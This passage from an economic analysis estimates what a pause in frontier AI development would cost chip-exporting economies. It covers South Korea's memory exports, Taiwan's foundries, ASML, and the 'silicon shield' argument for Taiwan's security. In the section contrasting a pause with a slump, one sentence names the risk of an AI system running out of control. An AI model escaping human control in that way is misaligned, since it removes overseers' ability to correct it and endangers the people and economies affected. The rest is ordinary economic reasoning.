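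An AI crash could now do much more damage through debt than it could a year earlier. In October 2025, the IMF's then chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, thought a crash would mainly hurt shareholders because cash-rich companies were funding the boom without borrowing, according to Newsmax's *IMF: AI Investment Boom May Lead to Bust* (2025). But hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centres) now account for 10% of investment-grade bond issuance, up from less than 1% two years earlier, according to *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* by the IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026). Hyperscalers also invest in AI laboratories that buy computing from them, so trouble at one company could quickly spread to another. Slump forecasts from 2025 therefore probably understate the damage.

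Press estimates of the loss differ. Some put world GDP 1.1% lower by 2028 and American output 1.8% lower. 凤凰网 puts the fall in world growth in 2028 at up to 1.3 percentage points, and Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) puts the loss at 0.4% of world GDP by 2028.

The 1.1% is a loss in the level of GDP, while the 1.3 points are a loss in one year's growth. Both can be exact only if world GDP is about 0.2% above the baseline in 2027, just before the worst of the slump, which seems unlikely. The IMF charts its scenarios as effects on the level of GDP, so the 1.1% is the safer figure, and the 1.3 points may be the worst result in a range.

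The 0.4% probably comes from the IMF's Global Financial Stability Report. Geo News quotes a sentence about "weaker or less durable" AI investment, which closely matches a passage from that report in The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). The IMF report may assume a smaller shock or leave out some of its effects. If a single figure for a slump is needed, 1.1% is the better choice, with 0.4% as a low case.

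The American figure is surprisingly large. AI investment added about 0.5 percentage points to American growth in 2025, so losing that contribution for two years would lower GDP by about 1%. Much of the rest of the loss probably comes from lower household wealth and tighter credit, which a pause might affect much less.

The two figures also imply that countries other than the United States would lose roughly 0.9–1.0% of their combined GDP, which is more than half of the world's loss. Both results hold whether we use the US share of world GDP adjusted for price differences between countries (about 15%) or the share at market exchange rates (about a quarter).

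Losses would vary widely around that average, and Asia is the most exposed region outside the United States. Georgieva said the boom could add 0.5–1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies and 0.2–0.8 points in its emerging ones (Khaleej Times, *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%*, 2026). If that boost disappeared for two years, GDP would be 1–2% lower in advanced Asia and 0.4–1.6% lower in emerging Asia. These are rough upper estimates of the trade loss, because the IMF's baseline already assumes that the boom will fade. Taiwan and South Korea would probably lose more than the regional average, because they supply almost two-thirds of the extra trade in computing hardware (Business Standard, *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists*).

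Europe would feel a slump too. The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for the euro zone from 0.9% to 1.1%, partly because of AI investment and German chemical production for the AI supply chain, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). It raised Britain's by 0.3 percentage points because of larger AI investment. These revisions show where the boom is reaching, but they measure changes since the July forecast, not how much each economy could lose.

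Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said even this slump was unlikely to cause a global recession.

### Market falls in September and November

On 14 September, days after Amodei called for slower AI development, investors sold chip shares across Asia, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI末日論 重創亞洲晶片股* from 聯合新聞網. After the Democrats won the US midterm elections in November, Korean shares fell because investors feared the party would restrict data-centre construction, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip-driven growth faces risks from potential US data center curbs*.

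| Share or index | 14 September | Three sessions after the midterms |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Korean memory maker | −6% | −19.03% |
| Samsung, Korean memory and electronics maker | −4% | −14.03% |
| Kospi, main Korean index | More than −3% | −10.43% |
| Kosdaq, secondary Korean index | — | −8.54% |
| Kioxia, Japanese memory maker | Nearly −10% during the day | — |
| TSMC, Taiwanese chip maker | −1.24% | — |
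| Taiex, main Taiwanese index | −0.7% | — |

In September, SK Hynix's stock fell about five times as much as TSMC's. Taiwan and South Korea are both central to the hardware trade, so export shares alone would not have predicted such a gap. The reason may be that memory prices swing more than the price of making processors, so investors expect memory makers' profits to fall further when orders weaken. SK Hynix also fell more than Samsung in both episodes, which fits its larger share of the high-bandwidth memory market.

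The gap between companies' share price falls is better evidence than the size of any one fall, because investors were also expecting the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week, which tends to lower most share prices. Some also doubted that AI profits could support such high spending. But memory shares may be more volatile than TSMC's, whatever the news.

A share price also reflects how likely investors think an event is:

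Fall in share price ≈ rise in the probability of a pause × fall in the share if a pause happened

Suppose the calls for a slowdown caused the whole of the September fall. If they raised investors' estimate of the probability of a pause by 10 percentage points, the fall implies that investors expected a pause to reduce SK Hynix's value by 60% and TSMC's by 12%. If they raised it by 20 points, the expected losses would be 30% and 6%. The rise could not have been less than six points, because SK Hynix would then have to lose more than its entire value in a pause. An essay that did not propose a pause seems unlikely to have raised the probability that much, so other news probably caused part of the fall.

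The November episode has another problem, because the market had already been falling for months. The Kospi lost 48% between its record on 22 June and about 20 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia has less to fear from the AI correction*, an opinion column. The three sessions after the election account for only about a sixth of that fall, after allowing for compounding. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported that the index fell 5.5% on 13 October, three weeks before the election, amid a sell-off of AI shares across Asia.

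Several other shocks hit the market that autumn. American technology shares fell sharply, investors worried about AI companies' debts, and Nvidia faced a spying scandal as American authorities investigated whether its chips had reached China through Southeast Asia. New American rules were also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Some of this news may have come after the three sessions, but the slide had begun in early October.

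Subtracting the Kosdaq's 8.54% fall is one way to separate the chip makers' losses from the general decline. It leaves about 10.5 percentage points for SK Hynix and 5.5 for Samsung. This probably removes too much, because some Kosdaq companies supply chip makers and many others depend on an economy that chips support. Investors may also have expected a Democratic win, in which case some of the effect was already in prices before the vote.

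Taiwan's shares fell less in September, but by 19 November the main index had just had its worst week since 1991, and the financial regulator had tightened limits on short selling (bets that a share will fall). The smaller fall in September therefore does not show that Taiwan's shares are safe.

Also, investors in November feared limits on American data centres, which would differ from a global pause. Such limits would restrict chips for inference as well as training, but companies could build elsewhere. When Singapore stopped new data-centre construction between 2019 and 2022, investment surged in neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia. Companies would have fewer places to go under a global pause. The feared limits might also have been mild. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic governor-elect of Texas, which has about a quarter of America's planned data-centre capacity, said that approved projects could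 proceed.

Share prices are an even weaker guide to national income, because they can crash well before output falls, or without any fall in output. Korea's economy grew 1% in the third quarter, well above the central bank's 0.3% forecast, while its share prices were far below their June peak. Korean exports rose more than 80% in the year to September, according to 凤凰网.

### How a pause would differ from a slump

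Some differences make a slump too costly a stand-in for a pause, and others make it too cheap.

| Feature of a pause | Loss estimated from a slump | Most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Customers still want existing models | Too high | Laboratories, data-centre owners and chip makers |
| All laboratories stop together | Too high | American laboratories and their investors |
| The restrictions have an end date | Too high, if investors believe it | Chip makers' shareholders |
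| The law blocks purchases at any price | Too low | Taiwan and South Korea |
| Better models arrive years later | Too low | Countries that use AI widely |

If customers still wanted existing models, a pause would reduce chip orders by less than a slump would. In the earlier example with 100 units of chips, a cap on the largest runs reduced orders by 40 units if inference doubled and by 74 if it stalled. A pause would probably be closer to the first case and a slump to the second.

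Existing data centres might become more valuable. The Business Times column argues that stricter approval rules would raise their value, because demand for computing would be strong and supply limited. A pause that capped chip production could also raise it. But under a halt to training and research, laboratories would switch research chips to serving customers, which would at first lower the rent for computing. Existing models could keep their value for longer because no better model would replace them, although competition from free open-weight models might limit what laboratories could charge.

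If the laboratories all stopped training together, they would also save money without losing customers to a rival that kept going. Training, research and internal use make up at least 66% of Anthropic's compute bill, so the laboratories could become more profitable for a while, even as chip makers lost orders.

For chip makers, the same legal limit could make a pause worse than a slump. In a slump, chips become cheaper, and companies with plenty of cash can buy them while their rivals cut back. Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, pointed out that the large hyperscalers entered this boom with a lot of cash. Under a pause, even they could not buy chips for a banned training run.

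An end date would make a large difference to shareholders. Suppose a chip maker's profits fall by 45%, which is the largest fall in world orders in the earlier estimate for a halt. If profits would otherwise be flat and investors require a return of 8% a year, a five-year pause reduces the company's value by about 14%. If profits never recover, the loss is 45%. The 14% figure is probably too low for a real company, because profits usually fall by more than sales when a factory is expensive to run. A slump can end too, but nobody knows the date in advance.

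The IMF's scenario also stops in 2028, too early to include much of the growth lost to a five-year pause. Georgieva writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. If we again assume that half of that growth depends on new models, the loss after five years would be about 1.25% of world GDP, slightly more than the whole loss in the slump scenario. The loss by then could be smaller, because businesses take time to adopt a technology and the largest gains may come later.

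A pause with a limit on chip output may be closer to another of the IMF's scenarios, in which AI succeeds but chip makers cannot keep up with demand, so inflation and interest rates rise at first. The same could happen during a long pause if demand for inference outgrew the permitted supply of chips. Countries that rent computing would then pay more for it, and the owners of existing data centres would gain.

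A slump might also happen without a pause. If the IMF's slump has a 20% chance of happening anyway (an assumed figure), the expected loss is about 0.2% of world GDP in 2028. A pause could make a slump more likely by frightening lenders. It could also make one less likely by reducing the risk of an AI system running out of control or a destructive cyberattack using AI, either of which the IMF notes could destroy investors' confidence.

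## Estimate the loss to chip-making economies

South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, which sell AI hardware, beat the IMF's growth forecasts for the first quarter of 2026 by an average of 4.4 percentage points, Axios reported, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points. South Korea grew at an annualised rate of 7.5%, against a forecast of 1.8%. If the 4.4 points are annualised too, they come to about 1.1% of one quarter's output. That includes only the growth the IMF didn't foresee, so AI's whole contribution was probably larger.

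A pause would put much of this at risk. Korea would lose mainly because chip prices would fall, Taiwan because it would sell fewer chips, and the Netherlands because customers would cancel orders for chip-making machines.

### South Korea's dependence on memory

Chips made up 20.6% of Korean exports in 2024, according to *A tale of two Asian Tigers* (Jin, 2025). By October the share was 49%. In November it was 51.8%, and chip exports reached $63 billion, 265% more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The Bank of Korea found that four memory products accounted for about 77% of the increase in total exports between 2023 and the year to June 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's chip export boom exposed to U.S.-led AI supply chain risks*.

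Prices have risen more than shipments. The contract price of a standard memory chip for PCs rose from $1.65 in April 2025 to $27.50 in October 2026, according to *수출 42.7%가 반도체…AI가 끌고 가격이 밀었다* (권, 2026). Data centres bought so much high-bandwidth and server memory that ordinary memory ran short too. In the third quarter, Samsung's chip division kept 72% of its revenue as operating profit and SK Hynix kept 80%.

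### The Bank of Korea's scenarios

In October, the Bank of Korea modelled a slowdown in AI spending by large American technology companies in 2027. In that scenario, Korean chip prices would fall 10%, chip exports would be $50–100 billion below the earlier forecast, and GDP growth would be about 0.4 percentage points lower. The figures come from *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on the bank's written reply to a lawmaker.

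The Reuters report puts the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $40 billion in 2025 and $80 billion in 2026, which is almost certainly wrong. 권 gives $465 billion and $957 billion for AI spending by the nine largest technology companies, so the Reuters figures look ten times too small. The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 carried the same numbers, which suggests that the error came from Reuters or from the reply. Korean speakers count large sums in units of 100 million, so a translator can easily drop a zero.

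The export figures pass a rough check. At November's pace, Korea sells about $750 billion of chips a year, so a 10% fall in prices would cost it $75 billion, which is in the middle of the bank's range. Anyone who wants to use the scenario in a negotiation should still ask the bank for the original reply.

The Bank of Korea published a harsher scenario on 26 November, combining slower AI investment, tighter finance and more memory chips from Chinese factories. Memory prices would be 15% below the baseline in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028, according to *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"* (홍, 2026). Growth would be 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027 and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028, leaving GDP about 1.6% below the baseline by then. Exports would still be above $1 trillion in 2027 and around $900 billion in 2028.

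These estimates have grown quickly. In May, the bank estimated that a slowdown in AI investment would take only 0.2 percentage points off growth in 2027, according to WAM's *BOK lifts S. Korea's growth forecast to 2.6% in 2026* (2026). The estimates are not strictly comparable because the scenarios describe different shocks, but chips have also become a much larger part of the economy since then.

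### Why income would fall more than GDP

In the invented economy, a fall in server prices reduced income but not real GDP. A fall in memory prices would have the same effect on Korea, because each chip it exported would pay for fewer imports.

Korea's chip boom shows the same effect in reverse. Real GDP grew 3.8% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s chip boom poised to lift consumer spending next year*. Gross domestic income grew 13.2% in the first quarter and 15.7% in the second, according to The Korea Times' *Korea likely to continue solid growth driven by robust chip exports* (2026). General inflation was under 3%, so it could explain only a small part of the gap.

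In the October scenario, the difference is about sevenfold. Governor Shin Hyun-song estimated that chip makers' operating profits would approach 700 trillion won ($520 billion) in 2026, more than a fifth of national income, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (2026). National income is therefore roughly $2.5 trillion. Losing $75 billion of export revenue would cost Korea about 3% of it, compared with 0.4 points of real growth. The loss would also take about a sixth off the $430 billion current account surplus that the bank was then projecting for 2027. (The current account records trade and income flows with the rest of the world.)

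The 0.4 points come from indirect effects. Chip makers with lower profits invest less and pay smaller bonuses, the government collects less tax, and shareholders spend less.

### Scaling the scenario to a pause

The earlier example with 100 units of chips shows how far orders from frontier laboratories would fall. If these laboratories place 45% of the world's orders for AI chips and reuse the chips they already own, and if inference doubles, world orders would fall by about 15% under a slower pace, 18% under a cap on the largest runs and 45% under a halt to training and research.

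Estimating Korea's losses from those falls requires two more assumptions. The first is that half of Korea's chip sales depend on AI, so a 45% fall in AI orders would leave 22.5% of its chips without a buyer at the old price. The second is that the price must fall 2% for every 1% of chips without a buyer before others will buy them. Neither figure has been measured, but together they imply price falls of 15–45%, close to the range in the Bank of Korea's November scenario.

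| Design | Lost export revenue, $ billion a year | Share of national income | Real GDP loss if factories keep running | Real GDP loss if they cut output instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower pace | 110 | 4.5% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Cap on the largest runs | 135 | 5.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Halt to training and research | 340 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 4.5% |

The first three columns of numbers cover the case where factories keep running and prices fall. The GDP losses in the third column are scaled up from the October scenario, at 0.4% for each 10% fall in price. This scaling seems to work tolerably well for price falls of this size. It would give a loss of 2.0% for the 51% fall in November's scenario, compared with the bank's own figure of about 1.6%.

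Scaling fails if factories cut output, as the last column shows. Statisticians value each year's production at the previous year's prices, so they will count 2027's chips at the very high prices of 2026. Computers, electronics and optical goods rose from 9.0% of the economy in 2025 to above 20% in 2026, according to 세계일보's *한은, 수출 1조달러 달성에 올해 성장률 3.9%·내년 4.1%로 대폭 상향*. If chips are 20% of GDP, a 22.5% fall in chip output takes 4.5% off GDP. The same fall a year earlier would have taken off less than half as much.

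Factories would probably keep running under most pause designs. Chip makers have margins of 72–80%, so prices could fall by around 70% before they lost money, and memory makers could sell to phone and PC companies instead. But if a treaty also held world output of AI chips to a fifth of its normal level, memory prices would fall by 80% on the same assumptions, to below cost for most production. Factories would then close some lines, and Korea would lose output as well as income.

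The estimated loss under a halt may be too high. It equals about four-fifths of the 576 trillion won ($430 billion) that the Bank of Korea estimates the boom has added to companies' value added in 2026, compared with the trend of the past decade. To cause a loss that large, a halt would have to undo most of the boom within a year, even while inference kept growing. But memory prices rose almost seventeenfold in 18 months, so they may respond even more strongly than the example assumes, which would make the loss larger.

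Multiplying these losses by five would also be wrong for a five-year pause. New memory factories will start to add supply in late 2027 or early 2028, according to an industry source quoted by 권, and prices may then fall even without a pause. Korean chip exports went through five cycles between 2000 and the current boom, each lasting about three to four years, according to 세계일보's *한은 “AI 수요에 반도체 수출 호황… 경상 흑자 820억불 넘길 듯”*. But the quantity at stake would keep growing. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI infrastructure to grow 39% in 2027 and 19% in 2028, which would put 2028 purchases about 65% above their 2026 level.

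### Who in Korea would bear the loss

The Bank of Korea traced who ends up with the extra 576 trillion won from the chip boom once wages, dividends and taxes are paid, according to 세계일보's *한은 "반도체 호황이 더한 576조원…내년부터 내수 뒷받침"*. Companies keep 57%, the government gets 31%, households get 7%, and banks and foreign investors get the rest. If a loss were split the same way, a halt would cost the government about $105 billion a year and households about $24 billion.

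The government would find it hard to lose that much tax revenue because it has already included part of the windfall in its 2027 budget. Companies could absorb a loss more easily, since the bank expects them to save about four-fifths of their share, or 266 trillion won, mostly as cash and deposits.

Few workers share directly in the boom. *AI riches fuel economic divide in chip powerhouse countries of Asia*, by Tobin and Edmondson, reports that Samsung agreed to pay 10.5% of its operating profit in bonuses, which could give workers in its chip division as much as $430,000 each, while the average Korean earned about $2,800 a month last year. Household spending fell 0.2% in the third quarter despite the boom.

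Households are more exposed through their savings. As of June, Samsung and SK Hynix accounted for nearly 83% of retail investors' net share purchases on the main Korean market this year, and some older people had cashed in life insurance to buy chip stocks. The companies' lost profits already account for shareholders' losses, but those losses would make a pause unpopular with many more people than work in the industry.

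Cheaper memory would help some Korean businesses, including two of Samsung's. Samsung paid 263% more for smartphone memory in the first nine months of 2026 than it did on average in 2025. In the third quarter, its phone and network business lost 600 billion won, and its television and appliance business lost another 200 billion. These losses are tiny next to the 190 trillion won that the two chip makers earned in the same quarter.

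### Taiwan and the difference between memory and foundries

Taiwan's growth has also far exceeded official forecasts. In December 2025, its central bank (中央銀行) raised its 2025 growth estimate from 4.55% to 7.31% after AI demand exceeded its expectations (*國內經濟及通膨展望*, 2025). Its 3.67% forecast for 2026 now looks too low. First-quarter growth beat the IMF's forecast, and in November manufacturers' new orders grew at their fastest pace since August 2021.

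Integrated circuits made up 34.7% of Taiwan's exports in 2024, according to Jin. Taiwan's monthly exports passed Korea's for the first time in August 2025, when Korea was exporting about $58 billion a month. At that pace and share, Taiwan would export about $240 billion of circuits a year, equal to 27% of its $884 billion GDP. August was a strong month for 2025, but exports have grown since.

A processor for an AI data centre follows one customer's design, so a foundry cannot sell it to a phone company if that customer no longer wants it. TSMC would have to win orders for other processors or leave equipment idle. Memory is closer to a standard product, so a memory maker can usually find another buyer by cutting its price. AMRO's *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) describes Korea as highly sensitive to technology cycles because memory dominates its chip exports. A foundry's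 prices are probably steadier than a memory maker's, but its sales volume could fall more in a pause.

For Taiwan, it therefore makes sense to assume that prices hold and volumes fall. Many of its circuit exports contain imported parts, including Korean memory. If half the value of these exports stays in Taiwan, they provide about 14% of GDP. The estimated loss depends on how much of that 14% comes from AI.

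| Share of Taiwan's circuit exports that depends on AI (assumed) | Fall in circuit exports under a halt | Loss, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 15% | 2.0% |
| One half | 22.5% | 3.1% |
| Two thirds | 30% | 4.1% |

TSMC's quarterly results are the best source for narrowing this range. The company reports revenue by product type, but its high-performance computing category also includes processors for ordinary computers and servers, so that category's share of revenue is an upper limit on the AI share.

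The estimate leaves out the Taiwanese companies that assemble most of the world's AI servers. Taiwan would lose much less than these companies would lose in sales, because most of a server's price is the chips inside it. The estimate also leaves out investment in Taiwan. Taiwan's central bank expected companies to keep building chip capacity and data centres there, and a long pause would give them reason to stop.

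Taiwan's loss looks smaller than Korea's largely because the data are older and the example holds prices steady. Measured in real GDP, the losses are similar, at about 2–4% for Taiwan and 1.8–4.5% for Korea. Taiwan's government would also have to weigh how lower global demand for its chips would affect its security.

Inside Taiwan, much of the gain goes to shareholders. TSMC makes up more than 40% of the main share index. Tobin and Edmondson report that ordinary salaries have barely grown and some companies outside the technology sector have closed or put day labourers on unpaid leave. Taiwan's central bank has warned of an economy in which "the wealthy thrive" while people on low incomes struggle. Workers outside the technology sector would lose less from a pause, unless the government cut spending when its tax revenue fell.

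### The Netherlands and Japan

ASML's sales depend on how fast chip makers are expanding, so its sales could fall sharply even if chip output stayed the same. Suppose chip makers buy 20 lithography machines a year from ASML, 5 to replace old ones and 15 to expand. If a pause ends all expansion, ASML's sales fall to 5 machines a year, a drop of 75%. If only half of the expansion is for AI and the pause ends only that half, sales fall to 12 or 13, a drop of almost 40%.

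The effect on the Netherlands depends on how large ASML is relative to the Dutch economy. If its sales equal 3% of Dutch GDP and half of their value stays in the country (both assumed), the two falls would cost about 1.1% and 0.6% of GDP a year. An analyst can replace both assumptions with figures from ASML's annual report and the Dutch national accounts, and should subtract the profits that belong to foreign shareholders from the total, as in the invented economy above.

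About 60% of Korea's investment in chip-making equipment goes on imports, according to 세계일보's *반도체 쏠림에 우려 목소리… 한은 경고한 ‘한국판 네덜란드병’은?*. If Samsung and SK Hynix cancelled $10 billion of machines, foreign suppliers would therefore lose about $6 billion in sales, and Korea itself would lose much less than $10 billion.

ASML's existing orders would delay the loss. New orders might recover before a fixed-length pause ended, because factories need machines well before they can produce chips. The MIRI draft's limits on trade in chip-making machines could stop replacement sales as well as new ones.

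Japan also sells machines, along with materials that factories use up. Japanese firms have 53% of the market for silicon wafers, according to Quach and Huang, as well as large shares in coating equipment and chemicals. If memory factories kept running during a pause, they would keep buying wafers and chemicals, so this part of Japan's income would be fairly safe. Equipment sales would probably fall like ASML's. Japan also makes memory, and Kioxia's shares were among the hardest hit in September.

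The IMF estimates that the boom could add 0.5–1 percentage point to growth in advanced Asia. Japan's loss from hardware is probably below that range, at less than 0.5% of GDP a year, because Korea and Taiwan raise the average and Japan's economy is much larger and less dependent on chips than theirs.

### Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore

Much of the hardware that Malaysia and Thailand export contains imported chips, so export figures overstate the two countries' exposure more than Korea's. Their losses could still be near the top of the IMF's range for emerging Asia, 0.2–0.8 points of growth, because they export more hardware than most of their neighbours.

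Data-centre construction makes these economies more exposed to a pause. But some projects may stall even without one, because Nvidia has asked its partners to suspend shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia under new American limits.

In Singapore, the hardware loss may matter less than slower improvement in the AI its businesses use. Quach and Huang cite an estimate that 42.2% of Singapore's workers are in jobs that generative AI could affect, compared with 22.9% across South-East Asia.

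### How the economies compare

The table shows the losses from a halt to frontier training and research as a share of GDP or national income in the first full year. The figures for Japan and South-East Asia are upper limits based on the IMF's regional estimates.

| Economy | Loss of income | Loss of real GDP | Main cause of the loss | Least certain assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 13.5% | 1.8–4.5% | Lower memory prices | How far prices would fall |
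| Taiwan | 2–4% | 2–4% | Fewer processors sold | AI's share of circuit exports |
| Netherlands | 0.6–1.1% | 0.6–1.1% | Fewer machines sold | ASML's weight in GDP |
| Japan | Below 0.5% | Below 0.5% | Fewer machines sold | Japan's share of the regional gain |
| Singapore | Up to 1% | Up to 1% | Less hardware trade and construction | Singapore's share of the regional gain |
| Malaysia and Thailand | Up to 0.8% | Up to 0.8% | Less assembly and construction | How much export value stays at home |

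Korea would lose the most on either measure if the upper estimates are right, but its estimates also have the widest range. A slower pace would cost Korea about a third as much as a halt. Even a slower pace could be expensive for the Netherlands if chip makers had enough capacity and stopped expanding.

### What contracts and other buyers would cushion

Governor Shin was confident about 2027 because of chip makers' orders and long-term contracts. The Korea Times suggested that such contracts could soften a short-term fall in demand. These contracts would help most in the first year or two of a pause, if they fix the price as well as the quantity. A contract that lets the price follow the market would keep factories busy but do little to protect Korean income.

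Unlike an ordinary slump, a pause might also let buyers cancel chip contracts without paying, if a treaty made the purchases illegal. Chips for inference would remain legal under most pause designs, so contracts for those would be harder to escape. If a buyer did have to pay, part of the loss would shift from Korea to American technology companies, and an analyst adding up national losses would have to subtract that part from Korea's total and add it to the American one.

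Buyers outside AI could take a large quantity of memory. In 2022, phones accounted for 44% of Korea's chip exports and servers of all kinds for only 20.6%, according to 김, in *한은 “모바일·서버, 美·中 의존도 높은 반도체 수요구조가 수출 부진 원인”*. Phone and PC makers have since faced a memory shortage, and some would buy more if prices fell. But they would pay far less than current prices, so these sales would protect Korean factory jobs more than company profits or tax revenue.

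Taiwan could fill some of its idle capacity with phone and PC processors, but the lines that package AI processors with their memory would be harder to reuse. Demand from other buyers would offset ASML's loss the least, because chipmakers would have no reason to buy its machines for new factories while existing factories can supply phone makers.

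## Add the security cost to Taiwan

A halt to frontier training and research would cost Taiwan about 2–4% of GDP a year in trade, not counting any change in the risk of a Chinese attack. China claims Taiwan as its territory. According to a popular argument known as the silicon shield, the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips helps deter China from attacking. If so, a pause that made those chips less important could make an attack more likely.

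### How chips might protect Taiwan

The journalist Craig Addison coined the term "silicon shield" more than two decades ago, according to Taipei Times (2022). In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, Addison (2000) argued mainly that chip users would have reason to defend the island. He thought American intervention was highly probable because an attack would cut off much of the world's computer hardware and wipe trillions of dollars off technology shares. He compared such an intervention to the Gulf War, which he believed had more to do with oil than with protecting Kuwait.

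The other mechanism is that China would harm its own economy by attacking. Hsieh (2019) finds both mechanisms in Addison's 2001 book and 2009 documentary. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable and cause economic turmoil on both sides.

The two mechanisms can weaken separately. More factories in Arizona would give Americans less reason to defend Taiwan, but China would still lose as much by attacking. If China learned to make its own advanced chips, it would have less to lose from an attack, but Americans would still depend on Taiwan.

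Critics doubt that chips matter much to either government. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth, because the United States has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, and Taiwan has been a major chip maker for at most two decades. If American support rests on these older interests, Taiwan would lose little protection when chip orders fell.

China's leaders may also want Taiwan enough to accept the economic damage. The Washington Post's *How China Will Take Taiwan* (March 2000) predicted an early attack, partly because President Jiang Zemin wanted reunification to be his legacy. No attack came, but that doesn't show that the shield worked, since American officials thought at the time that China couldn't invade. Even Addison accepted that Chinese officers might not realise what destroying a chip plant would do to the world's computer supply.

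Chip plants might even attract an attack. Chih-Yuan Lu, a Taiwanese chip executive, compared the industry to jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself, according to SemiWiki. Robbers will come for it, and two rivals may break it to keep it from each other. If he is right, a pause might make Taiwan safer by making its plants a less valuable prize. The long peace is consistent with all of these explanations, so we cannot use it to tell which is correct.

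### Which chips the world would still need

TSMC would probably keep most of its sales during a pause. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing made up 68% of its revenue, phones 21% and cars 4%, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Some high-performance computing revenue does not come from AI, so the two-thirds case in the earlier estimate for Taiwan is close to an upper limit.

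Even if the whole 68% were AI, a 45% fall in AI orders under a halt would leave TSMC with about 69% of its sales, and more than half of those would still be AI chips. Phone, car and weapons makers would need as many chips as before. Chips for weapons are probably a small part of TSMC's sales, but governments would have strong reasons to protect that supply.

A training ban would remove a smaller share of TSMC's growth if it began in 2030 than if it began now. According to data a TSMC executive presented in May, training and inference each account for half of this year's AI chip growth, but inference is projected to be far ahead by 2030 (Taipei Times, 2026).

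Any protection Taiwan gets from making chips depends on what buyers would lose if production stopped, which can differ from how much they order. A phone maker with no other supplier would lose as much from an attack during a pause as before it. AI laboratories would lose less at first, because the pause could free enough of their own chips to cover about a year of growth in inference. A blockade of Taiwan in that year would barely affect them, so they might press Washington less to break it.

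A pause would probably change China's potential loss even less. American export controls already stop it from legally buying the best AI chips. Taiwan is also preparing to make it a crime to ship restricted AI hardware to China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. An attack would therefore mainly deprive China of other chips, along with some smuggled AI chips. The MIRI draft could even give China more to lose, because it would normally let members sell each other AI chips, though sales to China would require Washington to relax its controls.

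### Orders can recover while factories stay abroad

Orders that fell during a pause could recover when it ended, but a factory built in Arizona would stay there. TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, and in December it began the fifth phase of its Arizona site, according to Newsday's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* (2026). The first plant already makes chips, and the second should begin high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC plans to start moving equipment into the third plant in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The full plan is for 12 plants and a research centre.

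Even so, TSMC is building more in Taiwan than abroad. It has 13 chip-making and packaging plants in development there and five or six overseas, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Taiwan's economy ministry expects the island to make about 85% of the most advanced chips (those below 5 nanometres) in 2030 and the United States 15%, according to TrendForce (2026). The ministry expects the split to be 80–20 by 2036. It made these estimates before TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans in July, so the American share could be higher.

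SemiMedia reports a larger estimate, in which the United States has 28% of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. That estimate probably uses a wider definition of advanced chips and includes other companies' plants.

Washington wants more than either estimate implies. In 2025 it proposed that the United States make half of the chips it uses, and Taipei refused, according to Taipei Times (2025). In January, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's supply chain to the United States. The Taiwanese economist Lien Hsien-ming expects less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production to move by the end of President Trump's term, according to Focus Taiwan's *Less than 15% of TSMC advanced processes in U.S. by 2029* (2026).

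Factory counts also overstate how independent the US is from Taiwan. TSMC sends the vast majority of its Arizona-made chips to Taiwan for packaging and aims to have advanced packaging in Arizona by 2029, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* (2026). Until then, an attack on Taiwan would also delay most of the chips made in Arizona.

A pause could slow the move abroad, because TSMC might first cancel its overseas plants, which cost more to run. But the terms Taipei agreed with Washington in January give TSMC a reason to keep its American plants. Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan will guarantee at least another $250 billion of credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. In return, companies that build American plants can import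 some chips free of any new national-security tariffs. A company building a plant for 100,000 wafers a year could import the equivalent of 250,000 wafers a year free of those tariffs during construction, and 150,000 a year once the plant was finished.

Washington had still not announced those chip tariffs in late November. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that Taiwanese chips above the quota would face a tariff of at most 15%, according to UDN's *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*. Even that rate could be expensive, because North American customers provide more than 75% of TSMC's wafer revenue. But if a pause reduced American orders, TSMC would need a smaller quota, so the terms might not save every American plant.

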